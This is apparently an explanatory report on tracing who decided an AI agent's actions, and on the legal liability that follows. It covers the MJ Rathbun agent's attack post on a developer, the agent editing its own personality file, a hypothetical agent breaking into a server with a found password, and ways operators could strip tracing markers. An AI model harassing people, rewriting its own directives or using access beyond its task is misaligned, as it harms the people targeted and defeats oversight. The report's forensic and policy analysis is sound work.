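Between two denials in this account, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". They probably left out a "not", but the sentence as written is an admission. The copy in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) has the same wording, so an investigator would have to ask the operator what they meant.

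The operator also shared the agent's `SOUL.md`, a file of plain-English directions for its personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included directions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down". But the attack arguably broke the file's "only real rule", which began "Don't be an asshole". The agent was also invited to edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had been added or changed. So even a genuine copy doesn't show who wrote the directions that may have led to the attack.

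### Three explanations for the attack

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his odds for each. The odds are a personal judgement, with no calculation behind them.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence | Log entry that would have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | Activity day and night, a later apology, the operator's denial | A complete record of the operator's messages before publication, with no order or approval among them |
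| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator was anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and waited six days | A message ordering the post, or an approval of it |
| A person posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent make this kind of attack before | The runtime's record of the command that published the post, showing whether a model or a person issued it |

The activity data is good evidence that software was running. The Shamblog instalment subtitled *Forensics and More Fallout* shows MJ Rathbun working at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. Hardly anyone could keep that up by hand, but the operator could still have ordered the attack with a one-line message in the seventh hour. Shambaugh wrote at this stage that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

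The writing also doesn't show who decided on the attack. The agent produced its research and two posts of about 1,000 words too quickly for a person working by hand, and the posts had factual errors and a style typical of AI. They used straight apostrophes, while the operator's own post had curly ones and spelling mistakes. These clues suggest that a model wrote the attack, but it could have done so at the operator's request.

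There is less evidence on whether the operator gave an order. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator wanted to cause trouble. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising the blog. The agent posted a copy of `SOUL.md` there that matches the operator's, apart from some missing lines at the end. The operator could also post to the blog, so the two copies aren't independent. In a GitHub comment, the agent wrote that its guidance to stop arguing came after the incident. It also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh put little weight on the comment.

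A cryptocurrency named after the agent is also weak evidence of the operator's motive. Someone created it one to two hours after the story began to spread, and Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely to be behind it than the operator.

Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers two possibilities: either the operator wrote a combative personality file, or the agent made the file more combative through its own edits. "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a person's mistake, while other lines read like AI text, and Shambaugh suspects a mixture. A version history of `SOUL.md`, like those programmers routinely keep for their code, would have settled this by recording the author and time of each change.

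It would have been harder to prove that the operator gave no order. A log with no order in it is convincing only if the log is complete, and the operator controlled the computer that would have held it. The model companies may have had records that the operator couldn't edit, but switching between companies had split those records among them.

Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters less than people assume, because in every version an attack like this is now easy to produce and hard to trace. That makes sense for people worried about being the next target. An investigator still needs to know which explanation is true, because ordering an attack calls for a different response from writing a careless personality file. Even if the attack was the agent's own idea, the operator had chosen to let the agent publish without asking.

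### Posting times on Moltbook

Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, as evidence that a person might have posed as an agent. He says the study attributed an estimated 54% of activity there to humans masquerading as bots. He probably means the 54.8% that Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion*. That figure is the share of accounts whose irregular posting suggested that a person had influenced them, not a share of activity.

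Moltbook became famous for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. To find out whether people had prompted these posts, Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a schedule that wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should post fairly regularly, but a person can make its timing irregular by prompting it between heartbeats.

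Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Here are two invented agents that each post five times in 16 hours:

| Agent | Hours between posts | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 | Autonomous |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 5.20 | 1.30 | Human-influenced |

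For agent B, the gaps differ from the average by −3, −3, −3 and 9. The squares of these differences are 9, 9, 9 and 81, which average 27. The square root of 27 is about 5.20, and dividing that by 4 gives 1.30. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

Only 9,838 accounts, 18% of the total, had the five posts needed for the test. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were mixed.

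The test can be wrong in both directions. Someone who types a prompt at eight every morning produces gaps of exactly 24 hours and a coefficient of 0, so the account looks autonomous. An agent that nobody touches might post at five heartbeats with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours, because it found nothing worth posting in between. Its coefficient is 1.04, so it looks human-influenced. An agent can also post on its own schedule and still be carrying out a person's plan. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs and posting rules, so a harmful post may not reflect the agent's own intent.

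Li compared the timing with two other possible signs of human involvement: promotional or task-like wording, and the type of Twitter account that owned the agent. Both had almost no association with timing, scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Li concludes that timing and wording capture different kinds of human involvement. But one of them may not measure human involvement at all, and Li had no posts of known origin to check against.

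The main check therefore uses a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline after researchers found a security hole. When it returned on 3 February, every agent needed new login details. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% "overall", and takes this as evidence that agents run by people came back first.

Li doesn't explain what the 36.9% is a share of. Irregular accounts made up 54.8% of the accounts Li could classify and 9.6% of all accounts, so that figure matches neither. Compared with the 54.8%, the share among early returners is still higher, but by 33 percentage points instead of 51.

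An early return may not show who was writing the posts, either. If every agent needed a person to log it back in, those that returned first may have had the most attentive owners. Elsewhere, Li contradicts the finding by writing that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did, with no manual work.

The shutdown may have created some of the irregularity. Li gives its length as 44 hours, though the start and end times in the study's methods are about 68 hours apart. An agent with 19 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, caused by the shutdown, would have a coefficient of 1.45 and count as human-influenced despite an otherwise perfectly regular schedule. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but no correction for the shutdown. Accounts that posted before the shutdown and soon after it would have this long gap, unlike accounts active only before or only after. That could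 explain part of the high figure for early returners.

Li's best-known conclusion is that none of six viral themes, including the religion and the hostility to humans, began with a clearly autonomous account, but Li could classify only four of the six originating accounts. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including none that looked autonomous. Li also found that the themes became less common after the restart, by a factor of about seven for posts hostile to humans. People may have been keeping the themes going before then, or interest may just have faded.

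Timing was much better evidence that accounts were working together. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's first collection, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A gap that short strongly suggests a shared script, but it doesn't show what part a person played in any particular comment.

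In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) conjecture that even a better test couldn't classify a single Moltbook post if the observer can't see the agent's instructions. An operator could have privately told the agent what to post and when, and the text, time, votes and replies would be the same as if the agent had posted on its own. If an agent responds to news faster than a person could type an instruction, the post was more likely its own, but a slow response could be either the agent's own or requested. Even a fast response could follow a standing instruction, such as MJ Rathbun's instruction to answer comments itself.

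Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that large groups of agents can differ in measurable ways. Li's percentages could therefore be roughly right for Moltbook as a whole but of little help to someone in Shambaugh's position, who needs to know about one post.

### Hidden marks in generated text

If an operator prepares in advance, the text alone can be enough to identify the agent that wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for reports or emails that several agents wrote together and somebody later copied without the logs.

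A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a score. The method shifts these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on a secret key unique to each agent. An auditor who holds all the keys can later check which agent's pattern the text fits best.

In a simplified version, each token scores +1 if it fits an agent's pattern and −1 if it doesn't. Five tokens from a report on Alice's clean-up might score:

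| Key | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `crm-agent-07` | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.6 |
| `dedupe-agent-02` | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The auditor would attribute these tokens to `crm-agent-07`. The real method uses finer scores and averages them over 64 tokens, because five tokens could easily fit the wrong pattern by chance. It moves along the text and marks a boundary where the best-fitting agent changes.

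In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two commercial models that had to attribute the text without any marks got 19% to 32% right. Older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent a key, reached 74% to 84%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having any kind of mark. The marks didn't significantly change the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems.

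A harder test produced much lower figures. Nian and colleagues took transcripts of failed tasks from the Who&When benchmark, removed the agents' names, and asked a model which agent had caused the failure. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the marks, depending on how it searched the transcript, and in 0% to 4.2% without them, which isn't surprising given that the names had been removed.

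In this test, the marks can restore the name of the agent that wrote a passage, but the model still has to work out which passage contained the decisive mistake. Even with all the names in place, it was right in only 33% to 54% of cases.

The method assumes that every agent cooperates and that nobody tries to remove or forge a mark. Editing also weakens it. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. A call to delete record 20811 is far shorter than 64 tokens, so the method would be little help in identifying which agent sent it. Nian and colleagues add in *Auditable Agents* that recovering names this way can't show whether an agent followed a policy and can't repair a log that somebody has altered.

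The post attacking Shambaugh was long enough to carry a watermark. If the operator's software had added one, an auditor with the key could have confirmed that MJ Rathbun had generated the text, making a human impostor much less likely. The watermark would have been the same whether or not the operator had ordered the post.

### Markers that lead to an account

Shambaugh also didn't know whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find out that needs no cooperation from the operator, as long as the agent uses a model hosted by an outside company. With MJ Rathbun, it could have worked like this:

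1. An authorised body, such as GitHub's abuse team, posts a comment where the agent will read it. The comment contains a made-up reference code.
2. The body notes when the agent reads the comment.
3. It asks each model vendor to search its logs for the code within a short period around that time.
4. A vendor that finds the code identifies the session and the customer's account.

In the Hugging Face breach, the two companies had no such method and made the connection only after separate investigations.

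An exact code is easy to search for. In tests with conversations and with an agent solving hacking challenges, the search found every code that reached the model. But an agent's software may drop the code when it summarises a page, and a hostile operator can remove it by rewriting all incoming text before it reaches the model.

For hostile operators, the markers are ordinary features of meaning or style, such as the topic of a message or the layout of a web page. The authority secretly picks several features from a long list and works them into what the agent reads. No single feature is unusual, so the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of the chosen set. With five chosen features, the results were:

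| Setting | Features needed for a match | Found with no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting assumes that the operator knows the full list of features but not which ones the authority picked. It worked well against five features in conversations. With nine features, the vendor still found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations, and the rewriting also removed 28% of the names in the messages. An operator who rewrites messages this thoroughly may therefore make the agent worse at its job.

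Even a low false-match rate produces many wrong matches when the search covers many conversations. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search period, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter rule that required six of nine features had a false-match rate of 0.20%, which would reduce the wrong matches to about 20, but it found only 79.0% of the marked conversations. The vendor would need other evidence before it suspended anyone. The proposal treats the result as a ranked list for staff to review.

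These tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking challenges, not a vendor's live logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the features easier to detect. The method can't find an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computer.

### What each method identifies

An account, an agent and a person's part in a decision are separate findings, and each method is suited to some of them.

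| Method | Account | Agent | Person's part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of posts | Can show that several accounts share control | Can suggest that software was running | Weak evidence at best for a single post |
| Hidden marks in text | No | Yes, if it used a registered key | No |
| Planted markers | Yes, at the model vendor | The session that read the marker | Not directly |
| Operator's statement | Yes, if they prove control of it | Yes, if they share its configuration | Only their own version |

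An account is also not always a person. According to Li, security researchers found, for example, that about 17,000 human accounts were behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that its exposed database let people post as any agent.

Planted markers may still be the most useful of these methods, because the account they identify can lead to a log. *Who Owns This Agent?* assumes that the vendor keeps the input and output of every model call for a limited time. For MJ Rathbun, the inputs would probably have included `SOUL.md` and any recent messages from the operator. An investigator with legal authority could have searched them for an order to attack Shambaugh. She would have had to ask every vendor the operator used, because the marker would lead only to the model that read it, and another vendor's model may have written the attack days earlier. If the vendor whose model wrote the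 attack had already deleted its records, she would have had the operator's account but not their messages to the agent.

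## What regulators require, and what follows for responsibility

An investigator often depends on records that a company kept only because the law required them. Before agents like Alice's were common, regulators in finance and driving had to decide how companies should record whether a person or a machine was in charge.

### The trader or the algorithm

Investment firms in the EU must report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which has applied since January 2018, lists 65 fields for these reports. Under Article 8, field 57 identifies the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision, meaning the choice to buy or sell a particular security. Under Article 9, field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, which includes choosing the exchange.

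Suppose a firm in Paris manages money for Paul Laurent, who has authorised it to pick his investments. An algorithm picks a share, and a trader named Marie Dupont decides where to buy it. Part of the report would look like this:

| Field | What it identifies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The buyer | `FR19620305PAUL#LAURE` |
| 12 | Who decides for the buyer | `969500EXAMPLE0000012` (the firm) |
| 57 | Investment decision within the firm | `VALUE03` (the algorithm) |
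| 59 | Execution within the firm | `FR19800113MARIEDUPON` |

The codes for people combine a country, a date of birth and the first five letters of each name. If Laurent had picked the share himself, the firm would leave field 57 empty, because nobody at the firm made the decision. If he had also specified how to buy it, field 59 would contain `NORE`.

An algorithm's identifier must belong to one set of code or one trading strategy, and the firm can never reuse it for another. A regulator can therefore trace a bad trade to a particular algorithm, which would be impossible if the firm reported only "the trading system".

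Each field holds only one name, so it can hide a shared decision. If Dupont and an algorithm both influenced the execution, Article 9 requires the firm to name whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. This makes it harder for the firm to pick a scapegoat after a loss. But if the criteria assign responsibility to a trader whenever she could have stopped the algorithm, the firm will report Dupont even for trades she never looked at.

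These field numbers come from the original regulation. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, consulted on revising the reports in October 2024, so a firm should check the numbers against the version in force.

### The driver or the car

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways. The driver can do something else while the system is driving but must be ready to take over. The first version, which took effect in January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

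Each car must have a data storage system that records handovers between the driver and the automated system. It makes an entry when the driver activates the automation, when the automation demands that the driver take over, and when the driver switches it off or overrides it. It also records emergency manoeuvres, collisions and any moment when the automation reduces or suppresses the driver's input. An invented extract might read:

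| Time | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 08:10:02 | Automation activated | – |
| 08:31:40 | Takeover demanded | Unplanned event |
| 08:31:46 | Automation deactivated | Driver overrode the steering |

If the car hit a barrier at 08:31:44, the automation was still driving, but by 08:31:48 the driver had been in control for two seconds. Knowing who was in control isn't enough to decide who was at fault. In the first case, an investigator would also want to know whether the driver could have responded sooner, and in the second, whether two seconds was long enough to avoid the barrier.

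Whether the driver or the automation counts as steering depends partly on a threshold that the manufacturer sets, and the log reflects that threshold. The driver's input must pass it to override the automation, so that someone who brushes the wheel doesn't switch the system off by accident.

The log must also show which software version was running at each event, and the manufacturer must protect the entries against manipulation. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, so an investigator who waits too long may lose the evidence.

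### Why Alice's request is harder to classify

Regulators could define the important decisions in a trade or a drive before anyone made them. A trade involves a security, a price and a venue, and the agreement between client and firm settles which of them picks the security. The driving regulation defines when the automation is active and what ends its control. Alice and her company had no such agreement about who would decide what counted as a duplicate, and no event marked when the agent began applying its own rule.

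An operator can create some of this structure for tasks it repeats. Alice's company could list the decisions that every clean-up requires and have the host record who settled each one:

```json
{
  "matching_rule": "crm-agent-07",
  "record_list": "crm-agent-07",
  "removal_method": "operator-config-12",
  "execution": "dedupe-agent-02"
}
```

The investigator could then see that the assistant chose the matching rule and that the operator's configuration specified deletion instead of merging. The record would be less reliable than a trading report if the host inferred the first two entries from the lack of an instruction. It also wouldn't help with a request that nobody had foreseen, because the host would have no list of decisions to fill in.

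### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has logging rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that filter job applications. Alice's clean-up of customer records would probably fall outside them. The Act calls the developer a provider and the operator a deployer, and divides the duties between them:

| Provision | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
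| Article 19 | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Operator | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some uses. Other EU or national laws, especially those on data protection, can set a different period.

Some products keep their logs for slightly less than the required six months. GitHub's audit log keeps events for 180 days, so it would drop the record of an action on 5 October 2026 around 3 April 2027, but the record would have to last until 5 April. An operator that relied on such a log for a high-risk system would need to export a copy.

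The words "under their control" in Articles 19 and 26(6) leave a larger gap. If a recruitment agent searched an outside company's database, that company's log might contain the best evidence of what the agent looked up. But the company would be neither the agent's developer nor its operator, so these two articles wouldn't require it to keep that log.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation. For most systems, it doesn't list the fields a log must contain. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) don't expressly require a log to separate the user's actions from the agent's, or to record who chose an action.

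The closest provision applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Article 12(3) requires logs from these systems to include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The logs would show who verified the match, but Article 12(3) doesn't require them to name the person who requested the search.

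Article 86 may indirectly push operators to record more. It gives people a right to an explanation when an operator uses a high-risk system's output to make certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision. If a recruiter and an agent both narrowed a list of applicants, and the log attributed every rejection to the recruiter's account, the company would struggle to explain what the agent did.

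A regulator could go further and argue that Article 12's requirement for an appropriate "level of traceability" already requires logs to make this distinction. If an agent uses hundreds of employees' logins, nobody can monitor its operation with logs that mix its actions with theirs. That reading is reasonable, but a company could counter that the drafters specified which people the logs must identify for biometric systems and did not do so for other systems.

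None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

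A technical standard could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. In 2025, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, reached the draft stage at which national standards bodies vote, and a draft can still change. Following even the final version wouldn't automatically show compliance with the Act, because under Article 40 compliance is presumed only when a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal.

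### Guidance written for agents

Official guidance deals more directly with agents, but most of it is voluntary. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked industry questions about logging but set no rules for it. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that year.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion to the Singapore Consensus, set out two principles. Traceable identity means being able to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct the agent's decisions as well as its actions.

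Dual identity and a record of permissions would do much to satisfy the first principle. To satisfy the second, agent developers should also record how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. For record 20811, such a log might show that the agent considered merging the two records but decided to delete one after reading a customer's note. This comes closer to identifying who chose the deletion than anything in Article 12, but it relies on the model's own account of its reasoning.

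According to the companion report, whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent. This is straightforward for Alice's assistant and its sub-agent, which belong to one company. It's less clear who would do this for a booking agency's agent and an airline's, because neither company coordinates both.

Bengio and colleagues also cite an OpenAI proposal for an action ledger, a list that lets the user check the agent's work without approving every step. With such a list, Alice could have noticed the same morning that the agent had deleted a customer she knew.

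Other governments have published similar guidance. Bengio and colleagues describe a Chinese framework that expects operators to log both system and user activities, which at least implies some way of distinguishing them. China's internet regulator has also called for a central register where people could look up who developed an agent and how it was deployed. Such a register might have helped Scott Shambaugh find out whose agent had attacked him, if the operator had registered it.

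Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs but does not mention tampering or the reconstruction of each decision. Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Regulation may be moving that way, but their conclusion overstates what the EU has enacted.

### A chatbot's promise and an agent's purchase

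Attribution here means finding out who chose an action, which is a different task from deciding who must pay for the harm. A Canadian case shows that attribution can matter little to that decision. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after purchase, and the airline refused the refund.

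Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though nobody at the airline had chosen to mislead the customer. Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and the correct policy elsewhere on the site didn't excuse the wrong answer.

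The decision has limited reach because it came from a small claims tribunal, whose rulings don't bind other courts, and concerned false information that a customer had relied on. An agent that deletes a record hasn't given anyone false information, so the customer would need a different legal claim.

A regional court in Munich took a similar approach to text that an AI system had composed. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the court held Google liable for summaries that connected two publishers to scams. None of the cited sources made those connections. The court called the summaries Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check the sources. Finding that the claim originated with the AI system made it harder for Google to blame anyone else.

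American contract law dealt with automated decisions long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. If Alice's shopping agent bought blue running shoes from a shop's automated checkout, she couldn't escape the contract merely by showing that the agent had picked the colour.

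She might still argue that the purchase wasn't hers. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act. The other side can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well its security procedure works. If a thief had copied the agent's token and ordered the shoes, evidence of who placed the order would matter much more than evidence of who chose the color blue.

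Under section 10 of the same model law, it can also matter who made a mistake. Suppose Alice orders shoes directly from a shop's automated system and types 10 pairs instead of 1. She can cancel if the system gave her no chance to correct the error, provided she reports it promptly, follows the rules on returning the shoes and hasn't benefited from them. The section covers errors made by an individual, so it wouldn't clearly help her if her own agent had ordered the 10 pairs, although other rules on mistakes might.

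The official comments on the Act treat an electronic agent as a tool, so the person using it is generally responsible for the results. They also allow for the possibility that programs will act autonomously, in which case courts may take that ability into account.

### Hacking that nobody intended

The agent's part in a decision matters much more when liability depends on someone's state of mind. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, generally covers intentional access without authorisation. A victim with losses of at least $5,000 can also sue under it.

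Suppose a company's coding agent can't get a file it needs, finds an exposed password and uses it to enter a supplier's server. If an employee typed "get into the supplier's server", she intended the break-in. If she typed "finish the report", it would be hard to show that she or her employer intended it, and the agent can't be a defendant. The supplier's losses would be the same in both cases.

The supplier could still sue for negligence, arguing that the company deployed an agent without reasonable safeguards when it should have known the agent was risky. The law firm adds that a Florida federal court let product liability claims against an AI chatbot company proceed in 2025 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Such claims usually concern a defect in the product, so a plaintiff may not have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

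Two lawsuits over OpenAI's agents could test these theories. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws, and argues that OpenAI can't avoid responsibility by claiming that an AI did it. OpenAI is contesting the case. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

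A bill in Congress would address the missing intent more directly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply parts of the existing hacking law to two groups:

- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking.
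- Developers would be liable, in criminal and civil cases, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

That summary applies "recklessly" to the agent, and it's unclear how a prosecutor would prove recklessness in software. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead said users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court could assess that by looking at what the user knew, which permissions she gave the agent and whether she ignored warnings. If the final law focused on the agent's behaviour, a careful operator could face a charge because the model did something unusual.

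Under the test for developers, an investigator would also need earlier test results, incident reports and staff messages, because a log of the break-in records what the agent did but not whether the developer had reason to know of the danger. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's alert of 27 June about the agents' message board might be an important record. A new criminal law couldn't apply retrospectively to that breach, but the case shows what kind of record prosecutors might look for in future.

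People would probably also dispute which safeguards are reasonable. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September that in many cases agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A rule that expected a person to check every step would be impossible to follow for many agents, and a rule that accepted any automated monitor might achieve little.

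The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position conflicts with much of his party and the White House, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

Senator Mark Warner introduced a separate bill with a similar name, the AI AGENT Act, in July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes his aim as a federal register of trusted agents that would have to put their users' interests first, as fiduciaries do. His proposal therefore mainly concerns agents' duties to their users, while Hawley and Murphy are concerned with victims of hacking.

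### Terms that make the user responsible

Developers' contracts often shift responsibility to users, the opposite direction from the Hawley–Murphy bill. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for everything she submits and for "all Actions", the term for what the service does on her behalf. She also acknowledges that those actions may not work as she intended. Under these terms, she is therefore responsible for the agent's choices as well as her own instructions.

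Anthropic's terms define actions as taken on the user's behalf and based on her inputs. If text planted in a web page led the agent to delete a user's files, she could argue that the deletion was neither and so falls outside the definition. But another clause makes her responsible for all activity under her account, so proving that the agent followed an outsider's instructions might not help her against Anthropic.

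The terms also exclude most claims for damages as far as the law permits, and cap any that remain at $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. If the agent destroyed work worth $5,000, a user who had paid $20 a month over that period could recover at most $120 under the terms, and possibly nothing.

Other companies take a similar position. X (2026) has told users that, under its terms from 9 October 2026, they are responsible for features that act autonomously for them. Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed four consumer AI products, found that all four implicitly left such risks with the user, and that a paid subscription hardly changed this. It also found that OpenAI's business agreement expressly denies any agency relationship.

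Business customers may have even less protection. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. UK law implies a duty on suppliers to use reasonable care and skill. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that the duty covers how the supplier develops the agent and doesn't guarantee that the agent will act correctly. Contracts often replace the duty with a promise to follow good industry practice, which might include detecting and logging incidents. A customer could then use poor logging as evidence that the supplier broke its promise, even if the supplier never guaranteed the agent's decisions.

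These contracts bind only the companies and customers that agree to them. A person whose data an agent leaked hasn't accepted Anthropic's terms and could still sue Anthropic. But those terms require the user to compensate Anthropic for claims arising from her use of the service, so she might end up paying, though consumer protection law in some places would limit such a clause.

### When "the agent decided" changes the outcome

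Suppose one of the nine deleted customers loses money because her order never arrives. The answer to who picked record 20811 has different consequences in different disputes:

| Dispute | If Alice picked the record | If the agent picked it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer claims compensation from the company | The company probably answers for its employee's mistake | The company probably answers for its tool's mistake |
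| The company wants to discipline Alice | She has to explain her choice | She has a good defence, unless she approved a clear list that included the mistake |
| The company claims against the agent's developer | The claim is weak, because the agent did as she asked | The claim is stronger, but the contract may exclude it |
| A prosecutor suspects deliberate destruction of data | Her knowledge and purpose are central | The prosecutor needs other evidence of a person's intent |

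The customer has little reason to care who chose her record. She can argue that the company failed to look after her order, and the company can't send her to the agent for compensation. She might care about the company's own choices, though, because evidence that it let an agent delete customer records without any backup would support her claim that it was careless.

Blaming the agent could even leave the company worse off than blaming an employee. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was pursuing her own purposes. Dickinson Wright argues that a company can't use this defence for software, because the law treats software as the company's instrument. On that view, if Alice had sent the customer list to a stranger to settle a private grudge, her employer might have a defence that it would lack if the agent had sent the list unprompted.

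The developer's responsibility often depends on why the agent made the choice. If the company had configured the agent to delete any customer with the same name and postcode, the developer could reasonably blame that configuration. If the agent ignored an explicit instruction to merge duplicates, and did so for many other customers too, the case for a product defect would be stronger. A log that records only `decided_by=agent` would be consistent with either explanation.

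Liability rules may also give developers a reason to keep fewer records. If a developer's liability depended on what it had reason to know, each near miss it logged could become evidence against it. The developer might therefore decide not to look for dangerous behaviour, or delete what it found as soon as the law allowed.

Courts and legislators can reduce that incentive by putting companies at a legal disadvantage when evidence is missing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person presents a plausible claim. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. The directive covers lost data only if nobody used it for professional purposes, so it wouldn't help Alice's company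 recover the cost of its nine customer records, but it could help someone whose personal agent deleted her family photographs.
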